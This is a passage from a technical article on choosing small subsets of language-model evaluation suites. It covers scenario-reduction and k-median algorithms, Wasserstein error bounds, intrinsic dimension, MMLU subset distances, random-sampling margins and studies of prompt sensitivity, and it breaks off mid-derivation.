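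Computing the distances between all pairs of scenarios took about six of the eight seconds. Backward reduction then sorted each scenario's neighbours by distance once, and moved down the sorted list only when a neighbour was removed. The same method worked less well for forward selection, which needed over two hours to choose 600 scenarios on a 180 MHz machine. Later implementations are much faster. Römisch recommends forward selection at least when the planner keeps no more than a quarter of the scenarios, a condition most reduced evaluation suites would meet.

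### Warehouses and clusters

Choosing the set K that minimises D(K) is equivalent to an old problem that computer scientists call k-median. In this problem, a company wants to build k warehouses, each next to one of its customers, so that the total distance from customers to their nearest warehouse is as small as possible. Here the prompts are the customers, the kept prompts are the warehouses, and k equals m.

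The better-known k-means problem uses squared distances and lets the centres lie anywhere in space. A stochastic program can often use such a centre, because the average of several demand curves is also a demand curve. But the average of several prompt embeddings usually isn't the embedding of any usable prompt, so an evaluator has to use an existing prompt near the centre. According to *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, allowing only existing scenarios at most doubles the smallest possible type-1 distance.

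Both problems are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. Medium-sized instances are still manageable as integer programs. For each prompt, the program has a yes/no variable for whether to keep it and continuous variables for the share of its weight that goes to each prompt, including itself. Exactly m prompts are kept, and weight can go only to those. For n prompts there are n² continuous variables, which is a million for 1,000 prompts and about 3.8 billion for 61,498. Specialised methods can handle more scenarios than standard solvers, for which *Scenario Reduction Revisited* puts the practical limit at roughly 1,000.

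That paper compared exact and approximate methods on 24 photographs, treating the colours in each one as scenarios. Each photograph had up to 1,024 colours, to be reduced to between 2 and 512. Forward selection took 2.2 seconds on average and the integer program took 1,350, with some runs reaching a ten-hour limit. Starting from forward selection's result and then swapping colours in and out took 2.6 seconds. In the paper's 16-colour example, the palette produced by swapping is almost indistinguishable from the integer program's, but forward selection alone misrepresents the yellow around the subject's eye. Such a small region adds little to the total distance, but a person looking at the picture notices the error.

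### How badly forward selection can fail

Forward selection did well on the demand scenarios, but *Scenario Reduction Revisited* proves that its approximation ratio is unbounded. An algorithm's approximation ratio is its distance divided by the smallest achievable distance, in the worst case over all suites.

The proof constructs a suite with one prompt in the centre and four clusters to its north, south, east and west. Each cluster is at distance 1 from the centre and has z nearly identical prompts. For example, the clusters could be templated questions about law, medicine, chemistry and tax, with a general question in the centre. The evaluator can keep four prompts.

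The best choice is one prompt from each cluster. Only the central prompt's weight then has to move a noticeable distance, so the total distance is about 1/(4z + 1). Forward selection picks the central prompt first because it is the best single representative of the full set. The remaining three choices can cover only three clusters, so the fourth cluster's weight has to move to the centre, for a total of about z/(4z + 1). With 100 prompts in each cluster, the best distance is about 0.0025 and forward selection's is about 0.25. The ratio is about z, so it grows without limit as the clusters get larger. According to the paper, adding several prompts at each step instead of one does not solve the problem.

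Backward reduction handles this suite correctly. It first deletes the near-duplicates, which adds almost nothing to the Wasserstein distance, until one prompt remains in each cluster and one in the centre. It then deletes the central prompt, because that moves only one prompt's weight, whereas deleting a cluster's last representative would move the weight of 100.

Chrobak, Kenyon and Young (2018), in *The Reverse Greedy Algorithm for the Metric k-Median Problem*, prove that backward reduction always has a limited ratio if the ground cost is a true distance. Their version recalculates the total distance at every step, like Römisch's. Suppose that j prompts are left and the evaluator wants to keep m. Match each prompt of the best possible subset with its nearest remaining prompt. This uses at most m of the remaining prompts, so there are at least j − m others. Deleting all of these others together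 would increase the total by at most twice the best distance, by the triangle inequality. The cheapest single deletion therefore adds at most 2/(j − m) times the best distance. Adding this up over all the deletions gives a ratio of at most

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − m)),

which grows like the logarithm of n. It comes to about 23 for 200 prompts out of 61,498. A factor of 23 would make most error bounds useless, but it is a worst case, and the demand scenarios gave nothing like it. Chrobak and colleagues also construct examples in which the ratio keeps growing with n, so no proof can replace the logarithm with a constant.

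Common clustering software has the same weakness as forward selection. The standard k-means procedure starts with randomly chosen centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points and repeats. *Scenario Reduction Revisited* describes a set of points with a large cluster, a second cluster half its size and a single distant point. With three centres, the procedure has about a 44% chance of starting with two in the large cluster and one in the smaller cluster. The distant point then never gets its own centre, and the ratio is again unbounded. Running the procedure several times and keeping the best result makes this failure much less likely.

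### Algorithms with a fixed ratio

Local search guarantees a distance within a constant factor of the best. The evaluator starts with any m prompts, tries exchanging a kept prompt for a dropped one, makes each exchange that reduces D(K), and stops when no exchange helps. On the five-prompt line, exchanging 2 for 1 is enough to turn forward selection's answer into a best pair. *Scenario Reduction Revisited* applies an earlier result on the k-median problem to show that the final distance is at most 5 times the best possible. Exchanging several prompts at once lowers the factor to just over 3. To guarantee a reasonable running time, the evaluator also has to ignore very small improvements, which raises the factor slightly. Starting local search from forward selection's subset is an easy way to combine the two methods, and the result can't be worse than that subset.

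Theorists have since found better ratios. After decades of progress from a first constant of 6⅔, *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) reached 2 + ε for any positive ε. Several groups went below 2 in October 2026. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.95, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 1 + 2/e + ε, or about 1.74, which is the best possible ratio for the general problem unless P = NP.

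The general problem allows separate lists of customers and warehouse sites. In scenario reduction, the kept prompts come from the suite itself, and the known limit is lower, at 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37. A good ratio is also easier to get if the ground cost is the straight-line distance between embeddings. Byrka, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a ratio of 1.72 for that case in *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics*.

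These algorithms show what is possible in principle, but they would be hard to run on a large suite, so local search is more practical. Several first find a solution with a few too many warehouses, then use a general method to remove the extra ones. According to Buhai and colleagues, removing c extra warehouses takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to c/ε. With tens of thousands of prompts, even n² time is inconvenient.

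An evaluator can bound the error without any of these ratios. Once the evaluator has chosen a subset, the redistribution rule gives its exact distance D(K), and the error bound L · D(K) holds for any method of choosing. The ratio only limits how much smaller the distance could have been with a better subset.

### Similarity gained and distance left

Machine-learning researchers often describe the same selection problem as facility location and cite a guarantee that appears to contradict the unbounded ratio. A subset's facility location score is the sum of every prompt's similarity to its nearest kept prompt. Yao and colleagues, who tested this method on AI benchmarks, note that forward selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the highest possible score.

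Suppose that ground costs lie between 0 and 1, and define the similarity of two prompts as 1 minus their ground cost. If S(K) is the weighted average similarity to the nearest kept prompt, then

S(K) = 1 − D(K).

The subset with the highest similarity therefore also has the smallest distance, and forward selection makes the same choices in both versions. The 63% guarantee and the unbounded ratio are both correct because they apply to different quantities.

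The guarantee comes from diminishing returns, which means that adding a prompt to a set never increases the similarity by more than adding it to a subset of it. At every step, at least one of the m prompts in the best subset would close at least 1/m of the gap between the current similarity and the best possible. Forward selection adds the prompt that increases the similarity most, so it closes at least as much. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of its original size, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

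The original gap is the whole similarity of the best subset, since an empty set has a similarity of 0. If D* is the smallest possible distance, the guarantee for the distance is

D(K) ≤ D* + 0.37 × (1 − D*).

The second term stays large even when D*, the best subset's distance, is small. If D* is 0.05, forward selection is only guaranteed to find a subset with a distance of at most 0.40, which is eight times as large. If D* is 0.001, the bound is still 0.37.

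For costs that can exceed 1, researchers measure the gain from a "phantom exemplar", an extra point that stands in for every prompt before the selection starts. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) defines the score of a subset as the average distance with only the phantom minus the average distance with both the phantom and the subset. *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2014) notes that maximising this score is equivalent to minimising the distance. The equivalence holds for the exact optimum but not for approximations. Moving the phantom further away raises all the scores and brings their ratios closer to 1.

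If the phantom is at a distance of 10 from every prompt on the five-prompt line, the best pair scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. Forward selection scores 9.0, which is 98% of the best score, although its distance is 25% larger than the best pair's. The guarantee for two prompts requires a score of only 5.8, and keeping prompt 2 alone would give 6.6. In the compass example, with 100 prompts in each cluster and the phantom at a distance of 2, forward selection scores 88% of the best, but its distance is 100 times the best.

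Yao and colleagues had a related problem with real prompts. When they used the similarities between all pairs, the first few prompts they kept accounted for nearly all of the attainable score, and the gains from later ones fell by several orders of magnitude. They therefore kept only each prompt's largest similarities and set the rest to zero. This gives later choices more influence on the score, but it also changes the ground cost. To get a bound with the original ground cost, the evaluator has to recalculate D(K) after selecting the prompts.

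The diminishing-returns argument is more useful for an evaluator who can run extra prompts. If forward selection continues until it has chosen t times m prompts, the gap between its distance and that of the best subset of m prompts shrinks to at most e⁻ᵗ of its original size. With transport costs between 0 and 1, 600 prompts chosen this way have a distance at most 0.05 above that of the best 200.

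*An improved approximation algorithm for k-Median* (2025) explains that, for arbitrary costs that break the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite ratio unless P = NP or it keeps about ln n times as many points as the subset it is compared with. For 61,498 prompts, that is about 11 times as many. One minus the cosine similarity can also break the triangle inequality, but less severely. For embeddings of length 1, it equals half the squared straight-line distance, so minimising D(K) with this cost is a k-means problem with existing prompts as the centres. Byrka and colleagues prove a ratio of about 3.67 for that problem, with no extra prompts.

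## How close a small subset can get to the full suite

A better selection algorithm helps only if some small subset is close to the full suite. When prompts differ in many independent ways, even the best small subset may be a large Wasserstein distance from the full suite.

### The worst case

*Scenario Reduction Revisited* proves a limit that depends on only three numbers. Take n equally weighted points inside a ball of radius r, and replace them with m new points, which can be anywhere in space. With straight-line distance as the ground cost, the best m points are always within

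r · √((n − m)/(n − 1))

of the original set. This holds for the type-1 distance and also for type 2, which averages the squares of the distances moved and then takes the square root. Type 2 is never smaller than type 1.

For 10,000 prompts and a subset of 100, the square root is √(9,900/9,999), or about 0.995. A single point at the centre of the ball guarantees a distance of at most r, so the other 99 points lower that bound by about half a percent. Halving the bound would take about 7,500 points.

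The paper proves the limit with semidefinite programming, but a shorter argument gives the same formula:

1. Leave m − 1 randomly chosen points where they are, and replace the other n − m + 1 with their average.
2. The mean squared distance of all n points from their centre of gravity is at most r². By the usual formula for the variance of a sample, the squared distances of the replaced points from their average therefore add up to at most (n − m) · r² · n/(n − 1), averaged over the random choices.
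3. Dividing by n gives r² · (n − m)/(n − 1), and at least one of the random choices does no worse than the average.

For some suites, nothing works better than this procedure, even though it doesn't search for representative points. In the paper's worst case, all n points are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. This arrangement needs n − 1 dimensions. Each pair of points is about 1.41r apart, so no point represents another better than the rest do. Every way of dividing the points into m groups gives the same type-2 distance, which equals the limit. The type-1 distance is r · √((n − m)(n − m + 1)/(n(n − 1))), or 0.990r in the example, so the worst case for type 1 lies between 0.990r and 0.995r.

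Keeping only existing prompts at most doubles the type-1 distance and raises the type-2 distance by a factor of at most √2. The type-1 bound comes from moving each group's weight in two stages, first to the group's ideal centre and then to the existing prompt nearest to that centre. The second stage is no longer than the average first stage, so the total at most doubles. For type 2, the squared distance at most doubles, which gives the factor of √2. The paper's examples show that neither factor can be much smaller in general, although its type-1 example uses city-block distance instead of straight-line distance.

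Since the type-1 distance never exceeds the type-2 distance, these results together show that the best 100 existing prompts out of 10,000 are at most √2 × 0.995r, or about 1.41r, from the full suite in type-1 distance. The equidistant suite nearly reaches this limit because the dropped prompts have 99% of the weight and each moves 1.41r, giving a distance of 1.40r.

Suppose r is 1 and a model always passes some of the equidistant prompts and always fails others. Its L is then 1/1.41, or 0.71, and the error bound is 0.71 × 1.40 = 0.99, which is exactly the weight of the dropped prompts. The bound allows for a model that passes every kept prompt and fails all the others, so it gives no information about the prompts the evaluator did not run.

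### Random directions in many dimensions

Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is a sum of d small terms with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, so the cosine's typical size is 1/√d. In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, that is 0.036. About 95% of pairs are within roughly 4° of a right angle, and the distance between two vectors of length 1 is nearly always between 1.36 and 1.46. If prompt embeddings were random in this way, the nearest of 100 kept prompts would typically be about 1.35 from a dropped prompt, hardly closer than a prompt picked at random.

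*Scenario Reduction Revisited* proves that points drawn from a suitable normal distribution get as close as desired to the type-2 limit if the dimension is high enough. In the paper's test with 100 random points in 25 to 100 dimensions, the average distance to the best reduced set approached the limit as the dimension rose.

The electricity scenarios were much easier to reduce than in the worst case. Going from one scenario to 50 lowers the worst-case limit by only 3%, but it lowered the measured distance by 68%. Six three-way choices determine each demand curve, so the curves vary in only a few dimensions even though each has 168 values. Questions about the same subject also tend to have similar embeddings, so prompt embeddings don't point in random directions. How well a suite can be reduced depends on how many dimensions its prompt embeddings vary in.

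### How fast the distance falls

In mathematics, quantization means approximating a distribution with m points. Aydin (2025) describes the central result, Zador's theorem, in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*. For a distribution spread over d dimensions, the smallest achievable distance shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/d) as m grows, because each kept point represents only the region around it. Halving the radius of these regions divides their volume by 2ᵈ, so covering the same space takes 2ᵈ times as many points.

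The table uses this rate alone. The theorem describes large m, so small subsets of a real suite can do somewhat better or worse.

| Dimensions | Distance with 100 points, relative to one point | Distance with 1,000 points | Increase in points needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 4 times |
| 6 | 46% | 32% | 64 times |
| 10 | 63% | 50% | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 79% | 71% | about 10⁶ times |
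| 40 | 89% | 84% | about 10¹² times |
| 80 | 94% | 92% | about 10²⁴ times |

The exact error is known for one simple case. Novak (2014), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, considers functions on a d-dimensional unit cube whose values at any two points differ by no more than the largest difference between the points in any coordinate. If m points form a regular grid, the smallest error that any deterministic method can guarantee for the average is d/(2d + 2) · m^(−1/d). In 20 dimensions, this is 0.476 with one point and 0.238 with about a million.

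A more sophisticated formula for combining the scores would not get around this limit. According to *Infinite-Dimensional Quadrature and Quantization*, the smallest worst-case error that any m points and weights can achieve over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 equals the smallest achievable Wasserstein distance. Novak adds that choosing each point based on earlier results does not reduce the worst-case error either.

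### How many dimensions prompts occupy

The d in the rate is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. For example, each point on a curved wire in space has three coordinates, but the wire has only one dimension, so doubling the number of points along it halves the Wasserstein distance. Aydin proves that, under a technical condition, the intrinsic dimension sets the rate for data on smooth surfaces.

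*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. The method compares each text's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be closer to equal when the dimension is higher. The estimates depended on the instruction given to the embedding model. For three large models whose embeddings have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, they were 11 to 16 with clustering instructions and 32 to 81 with search-query instructions.

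*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports similar estimates for variations of a single medical text. They ranged from 4 to 32, depending on which language model wrote the variations and how much randomness it used, while the embeddings had 768 coordinates.

Neither study used evaluation prompts. If the Wikipedia figures applied to them, 100 prompts would reduce the distance to about 66% of the single-prompt distance in 11 dimensions and to 94% in 81 dimensions. An evaluator could get a smaller distance by choosing the clustering instruction, but that instruction may reduce the distance by placing questions on the same subject close together. A model that passes one of these questions and fails another would then have a larger L.

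The true dimensions may also be higher than these estimates. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the nearest-neighbour method and related methods underestimate high dimensions, and that the gap grows with the true dimension. They also point out that a finite set of points, strictly speaking, has dimension zero. The distance between the subset and the full suite is exactly zero once the evaluator keeps all n prompts, so the rate usefully describes only subsets much smaller than the suite.

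Evaluators can avoid estimating the dimension by calculating D(K) for subsets of several sizes. They can also check whether any good subset exists, using an argument that *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) applies to distributions in general. Suppose that no prompt in a suite of 10,000 has more than 19 others within a distance of 1. Then at most 2,000 prompts, including the kept ones, are within that distance of a subset of 100. The remaining prompts, at least 8,000 of them, are each more than 1 away from every kept prompt, so every subset of 100 has a Wasserstein distance above 0.8 from the full suite.

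Near-duplicates make a suite easier to reduce in any number of dimensions. If a benchmark's prompts come from 100 templates, and prompts from the same template are never more than 0.1 apart, keeping one prompt per template gives a distance below 0.1. Adding more prompts then helps much less, because they only capture the small differences within each template. Weed and Bach prove that this can happen with random samples too. For a tightly clustered distribution, the distance first falls quickly as the sample grows, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension, then slows to the high-dimensional rate.

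### Distances for MMLU subsets

Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, measured Wasserstein distances for subsets of MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They chose questions in three ways: at random, by clustering, and by simulated annealing. The clustering grouped questions by earlier models' scores on them, after compressing those scores with principal component analysis. Simulated annealing is a search that repeatedly swapped questions to make the subset reproduce those models' overall accuracy.

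| Share kept | Questions | Random | Clustering | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 702 | 1.215 | 1.215 | 1.211 |
| 12% | 1,685 | 1.107 | 1.116 | 1.111 |
| 19% | 2,667 | 1.005 | 1.033 | 1.009 |
| 26% | 3,650 | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| 33% | 4,633 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.824 |
| 40% | 5,616 | 0.734 | 0.790 | 0.736 |

If L is 1, the bound for the smallest subsets is about 1.21, which is more than the range of the loss. Even with 40% of the questions, the random subset's bound is 0.73, so a model with a risk of 0.3 on that subset could have any risk from 0 to 1 on the full benchmark.

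The distances fall as the subset grows mainly because less weight has to move. When 5% of the questions are kept at random, 95% of the weight moves, so the average move is 1.215/0.95 = 1.28. When 40% are kept, it is 0.734/0.60 = 1.22. Keeping eight times as many questions shortened the average move by only 4%, which is expected if most questions are about equally far apart.

An L of 1 is not especially pessimistic here. If a model always answers one question correctly and always gets another wrong, and the two are 1.25 apart, its L is at least 0.8, so the bound for the 5% subsets is at least 0.97. The actual errors were far smaller. Li and Xiong took the square root of the sum of squared errors in estimated accuracy across all their test models, and on MMLU it stayed below 0.1 for every method and subset size.

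None of the three methods was designed to minimise the Wasserstein distance, so the best subsets of each size would have smaller distances than these, though it is unclear how much smaller. Weed and Bach prove that above two dimensions, the distance for a random sample typically falls at the same rate as the distance for the best possible set of points, so careful selection improves the constant but not the rate. That improvement could still be large for a suite with many near-duplicates.

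The calculation may also have inflated the figures. Li and Xiong embedded the questions with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors, and calculated the distances with the Sinkhorn algorithm. To make the transport problem faster to solve, this algorithm adds an entropy term that favours spreading each question's weight over many others. The distance under the resulting plan can't be smaller than the true Wasserstein distance and is usually larger. Li and Xiong do not report the strength of the entropy term or the version of Sentence-BERT, so the size of the effect is unknown.

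### One fixed model and a random subset

The Wasserstein bound looks especially weak next to a much simpler method. Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random, each time picking a prompt with probability equal to its weight, and takes the plain average of one model's losses on them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the chance of an error of t or more is at most

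2 · exp(−2mt²).

Setting this to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/(2m)), which is 0.136 for 100 prompts. The average is therefore within 0.136 of the model's risk on the full suite with probability at least 95%. The formula does not depend on the size of the suite or the number of dimensions, and it requires no embedding or Lipschitz constant. It assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the evaluator did not choose the prompts with the model's results in mind.

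The margin is ±0.051 for the 702 questions in the smallest MMLU subsets and ±0.018 for 5,616 questions. If the benchmark weights all questions equally, these margins also hold when the evaluator never draws the same question twice.

The margin also covers the model's own randomness, because the inequality applies to the score from a single attempt at each prompt. That score is between 0 and 1, and its average over prompts and attempts is the model's risk. The Wasserstein bound needs a separate margin for this randomness.

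Averages are so accurate because errors on different prompts tend to cancel. The average loss on 100 independently drawn prompts has a standard error of at most 0.05, whatever the prompts are. The Wasserstein bound does not account for this cancellation.

In the 20-dimensional cube, guaranteeing an error of 0.05 for every function in Novak's class would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ points. For one function chosen in advance, 738 random points achieve the same error with 95% probability.

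The Wasserstein bound holds with certainty for every model whose constant is at most L, but for any given model, Hoeffding's inequality holds for at least 95% of the subsets the evaluator might draw. The remaining subsets give misleading results for that model, and they may differ from model to model.

For any subset of 100 prompts, a model could pass all of them and fail everything else, and the subset would underestimate its risk by almost 1. If the developer finished the model before the random draw, the evaluator is extremely unlikely to pick those 100 prompts. But a developer who knows the prompts can produce a similar model by training on them, and the ±0.136 no longer applies. The Wasserstein bound still applies, though the training may have raised L. Drawing a new subset for each model restores the random guarantee, but models are then compared on different prompts.

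To use one random subset for many models, the evaluator can divide the 5% chance of failure among them. For K models, the margin becomes √(ln(40K)/(2m)). With 100 prompts, it is ±0.20 for 100 models and ±0.30 for a million, and it holds for all of them at once with at least 95% probability. The developers must have fixed all the models before the subset was drawn, or at least built them without any knowledge of it. The Wasserstein bound doesn't require this, but with the distances measured on MMLU, it is looser than the margin for a million models unless L is below about 0.25.

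Smooth losses help a random method too, but not by much in high dimensions. *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) gives the best possible rates for functions whose derivatives up to order k are bounded. The error falls like m^(−k/d) for deterministic methods and m^(−k/d − 1/2) for randomised ones. With m = 100 points, d = 20 dimensions and k = 1, smoothness contributes a factor of 0.79 and randomness a factor of 0.1.

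For the MMLU subsets of 702 questions, the Wasserstein bound is tighter than the random margin of ±0.051 only if L is below 0.042. Two questions at a typical distance of 1.25 could then differ in loss by only about 0.05, so the model would have to perform almost equally well on nearly every question in the benchmark.

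## Whether similar prompts produce similar losses

The Wasserstein bound is useful only if L is small, that is, if prompts with similar embeddings have similar losses. This condition often fails for language models because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, while a model's success can depend on a single digit or the word "not".

### Edits that embeddings barely register

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase. The cosine similarities to the original were 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the negation was closer than the paraphrase in about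 23% of cases.

A negation is even harder to detect in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars with a version that adds the words "very well". The two versions had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Embedding models also often misjudge numbers. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on phrases such as "3 meters". The two models they examined most closely both placed 2.5 metres nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike as text. The 24 models ranked pairs of measurements by closeness correctly 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The 13 embedding models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) averaged 54% on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, where guessing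 would also get 50%.

These similarities imply a large L whenever a model passes one version of a prompt and fails the other. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, so L is at least 1/0.2 = 5. Li and Xiong measured a distance of about 1.2 for small MMLU subsets, and multiplying it by 5 gives a bound of about 6 for an error that can be at most 1. If the ground cost were one minus the cosine similarity, L would be at least 1/0.02 = 50.

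When a small edit to a prompt reverses the correct answer, a model that understands both versions passes both, so the tiny distance between them does no harm. A model that overlooks the edit can have very different losses on the two. Suppose one prompt asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, another asks whether it is unsafe, and the correct answer to the first is yes. A model that answers "yes" 95% of the time to both has a loss of 0.05 on the first and 0.95 on the second. A model's responses can therefore change very smoothly with wording while its loss jumps, because the correct answer has changed.

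### Formats and graders

Evaluators often show a model several solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the separator between these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. A Llama model nearly nine times as large as the 8B one was just as sensitive. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

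Changing the separator throughout the suite produces a different configuration M with its own risk, and L need not be large for either configuration. The format affects L when it varies within the suite, as it does when a suite combines dozens of benchmarks. Two questions about the same fact can then have similar embeddings but different formats, and the model may handle only one format well.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The responses were graded both by the usual mechanical methods, such as matching an expected answer format, and by a language model that judged their meaning. With the language model as grader, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average rank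 correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

But an average can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. The Lipschitz assumption is about individual prompts, so these percentages matter more for it than the standard deviation of 0.005.

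### How often a rewording changes the result

Earlier studies found that rewording prompts had large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In more recent experiments, researchers check that the rewordings preserve the prompt's meaning and count the questions on which the result changes.

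In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. Across 13 models, average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But the most common result across all the wordings differed from the result on the original for up to 23% of questions.

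For Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, 23% of the results changed but the number of correct answers stayed the same. Some of these changes may not affect the loss, because the study counts declining to answer separately from answering wrongly on the factual benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, at least two wordings gave different results for 15% of questions with GPT-4.1 and 48% with the smallest Qwen 3 model. Faghih and colleagues also cite GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark in which small symbolic changes to mathematics problems caused large variations in performance.

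*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, using theorems from a library of computer-checked proofs. To control for difficulty, it compared the models on the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. At least one equivalent rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 5% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 42%. Models also differed in which rewordings caused errors. Reversing the order of a comparison, for instance from √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x, made Claude Sonnet fail 17% of the time and GPT-4o never. When a term was replaced by its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Claude 6% to 8%.

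Faulty rewordings can exaggerate these figures. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 automatic rewordings of one type in their own data and found that seven had changed the meaning. When they removed four faulty items from MathCheck, a published benchmark, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth.

Some systems are much more consistent. In *SecJev* (2026), four sizes of a model for security decisions kept the same answer for 95% to 98% of questions after paraphrasing, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But the 9-billion-parameter version lost six points on one network-security task and gained seven on another, even though its total number of correct answers over 1,400 questions changed by only one.

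Reasoning before answering seems to make models more consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models were more consistent with long reasoning switched on, and that larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) concludes that reasoning models are substantially more robust to paraphrase than the older literature would have predicted. It tested five frontier models, and only on moral judgments, which have no answer key.

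### Greedy decoding and averaged losses

Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs the most probable token. Its loss on a pass/fail prompt is then either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in probabilities can switch it from one to the other. The Wasserstein bound uses the loss averaged over the model's randomness, so if the model samples its outputs, the loss can take any value between 0 and 1.

Consider a question with two possible answers. Let Δ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, before it converts scores to probabilities. At sampling temperature T, it answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)). Suppose a rewording changes Δ from 0.1 to −0.1:

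| Decoding | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampled, T = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Sampled, T = 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

At temperature T, the loss changes by at most 1/(4T) per unit of Δ, so a higher temperature gives a smoother loss. Greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to zero, where no finite bound on the rate of change holds.

Averaging is less effective for long outputs. If a rewording changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.0005 at each token, the chance of passing can change by up to 0.5 over 1,000 tokens. Averaging also doesn't help when an edit changes the correct answer but not the model's response, as in the pregnancy example, where the losses of 0.05 and 0.95 were already averages.

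In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) bounded the change in the log-probability of the correct next token by the size of a gradient multiplied by the distance between the two prompts' internal representations. The gradient acts as a local version of L, but the bound is approximate because it ignores higher-order terms. For prompts that differed only in their template, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the first layers of Llama 3.2 3B to about 70 in the last, and the bound grew with it. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the template. They tested only models with at most 4 billion parameters.

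Faghih, Hua and Thomas all used deterministic decoding in their experiments. A reported change from right to wrong could therefore be a change in the averaged loss from 0.49 to 0.51 or from 0 to 1. An evaluator would have to run each wording many times to tell which. The averaged loss is probably smoother than the reported percentages suggest, but none of these studies measured by how much.

### A bound that allows exceptions

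In the earlier example, the five prompts at positions 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10 had losses of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Suppose a new model has the same losses, except that it always fails the prompt at 2, for a loss of 1. The evaluator again keeps the prompts at 1 and 8, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. She never runs the prompt at 2, so her estimate is still 0.19, although the true risk is now 0.39.

With the old constant of 0.05, the bound on the error is 0.04, but the actual error is 0.20. The new model's Lipschitz constant L is 0.95, because the loss changes by that much between positions 1 and 2. Using this constant makes the bound valid again but raises it to 0.76. A single prompt has made L 19 times as large, though the other four losses are as smooth as before.

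A weaker condition gives a more useful result. Choose any L, and call a dropped prompt an exception if its loss differs from that of its nearest kept prompt by more than L times the ground cost between them. Let v(L) be the total weight of the exceptions. The earlier derivation then splits into two parts:

1. Under the redistribution rule, the reduction error is the sum, over the dropped prompts, of each prompt's weight times the difference between its loss and that of its nearest kept prompt.
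2. A dropped prompt that is not an exception contributes at most its weight times L times the ground cost. These contributions add up to at most L · D(K), where D(K) is the Wasserstein distance for the kept set K.
3. An exception contributes at most its own weight, because losses lie between 0 and 1. These contributions add up to at most v(L).

So

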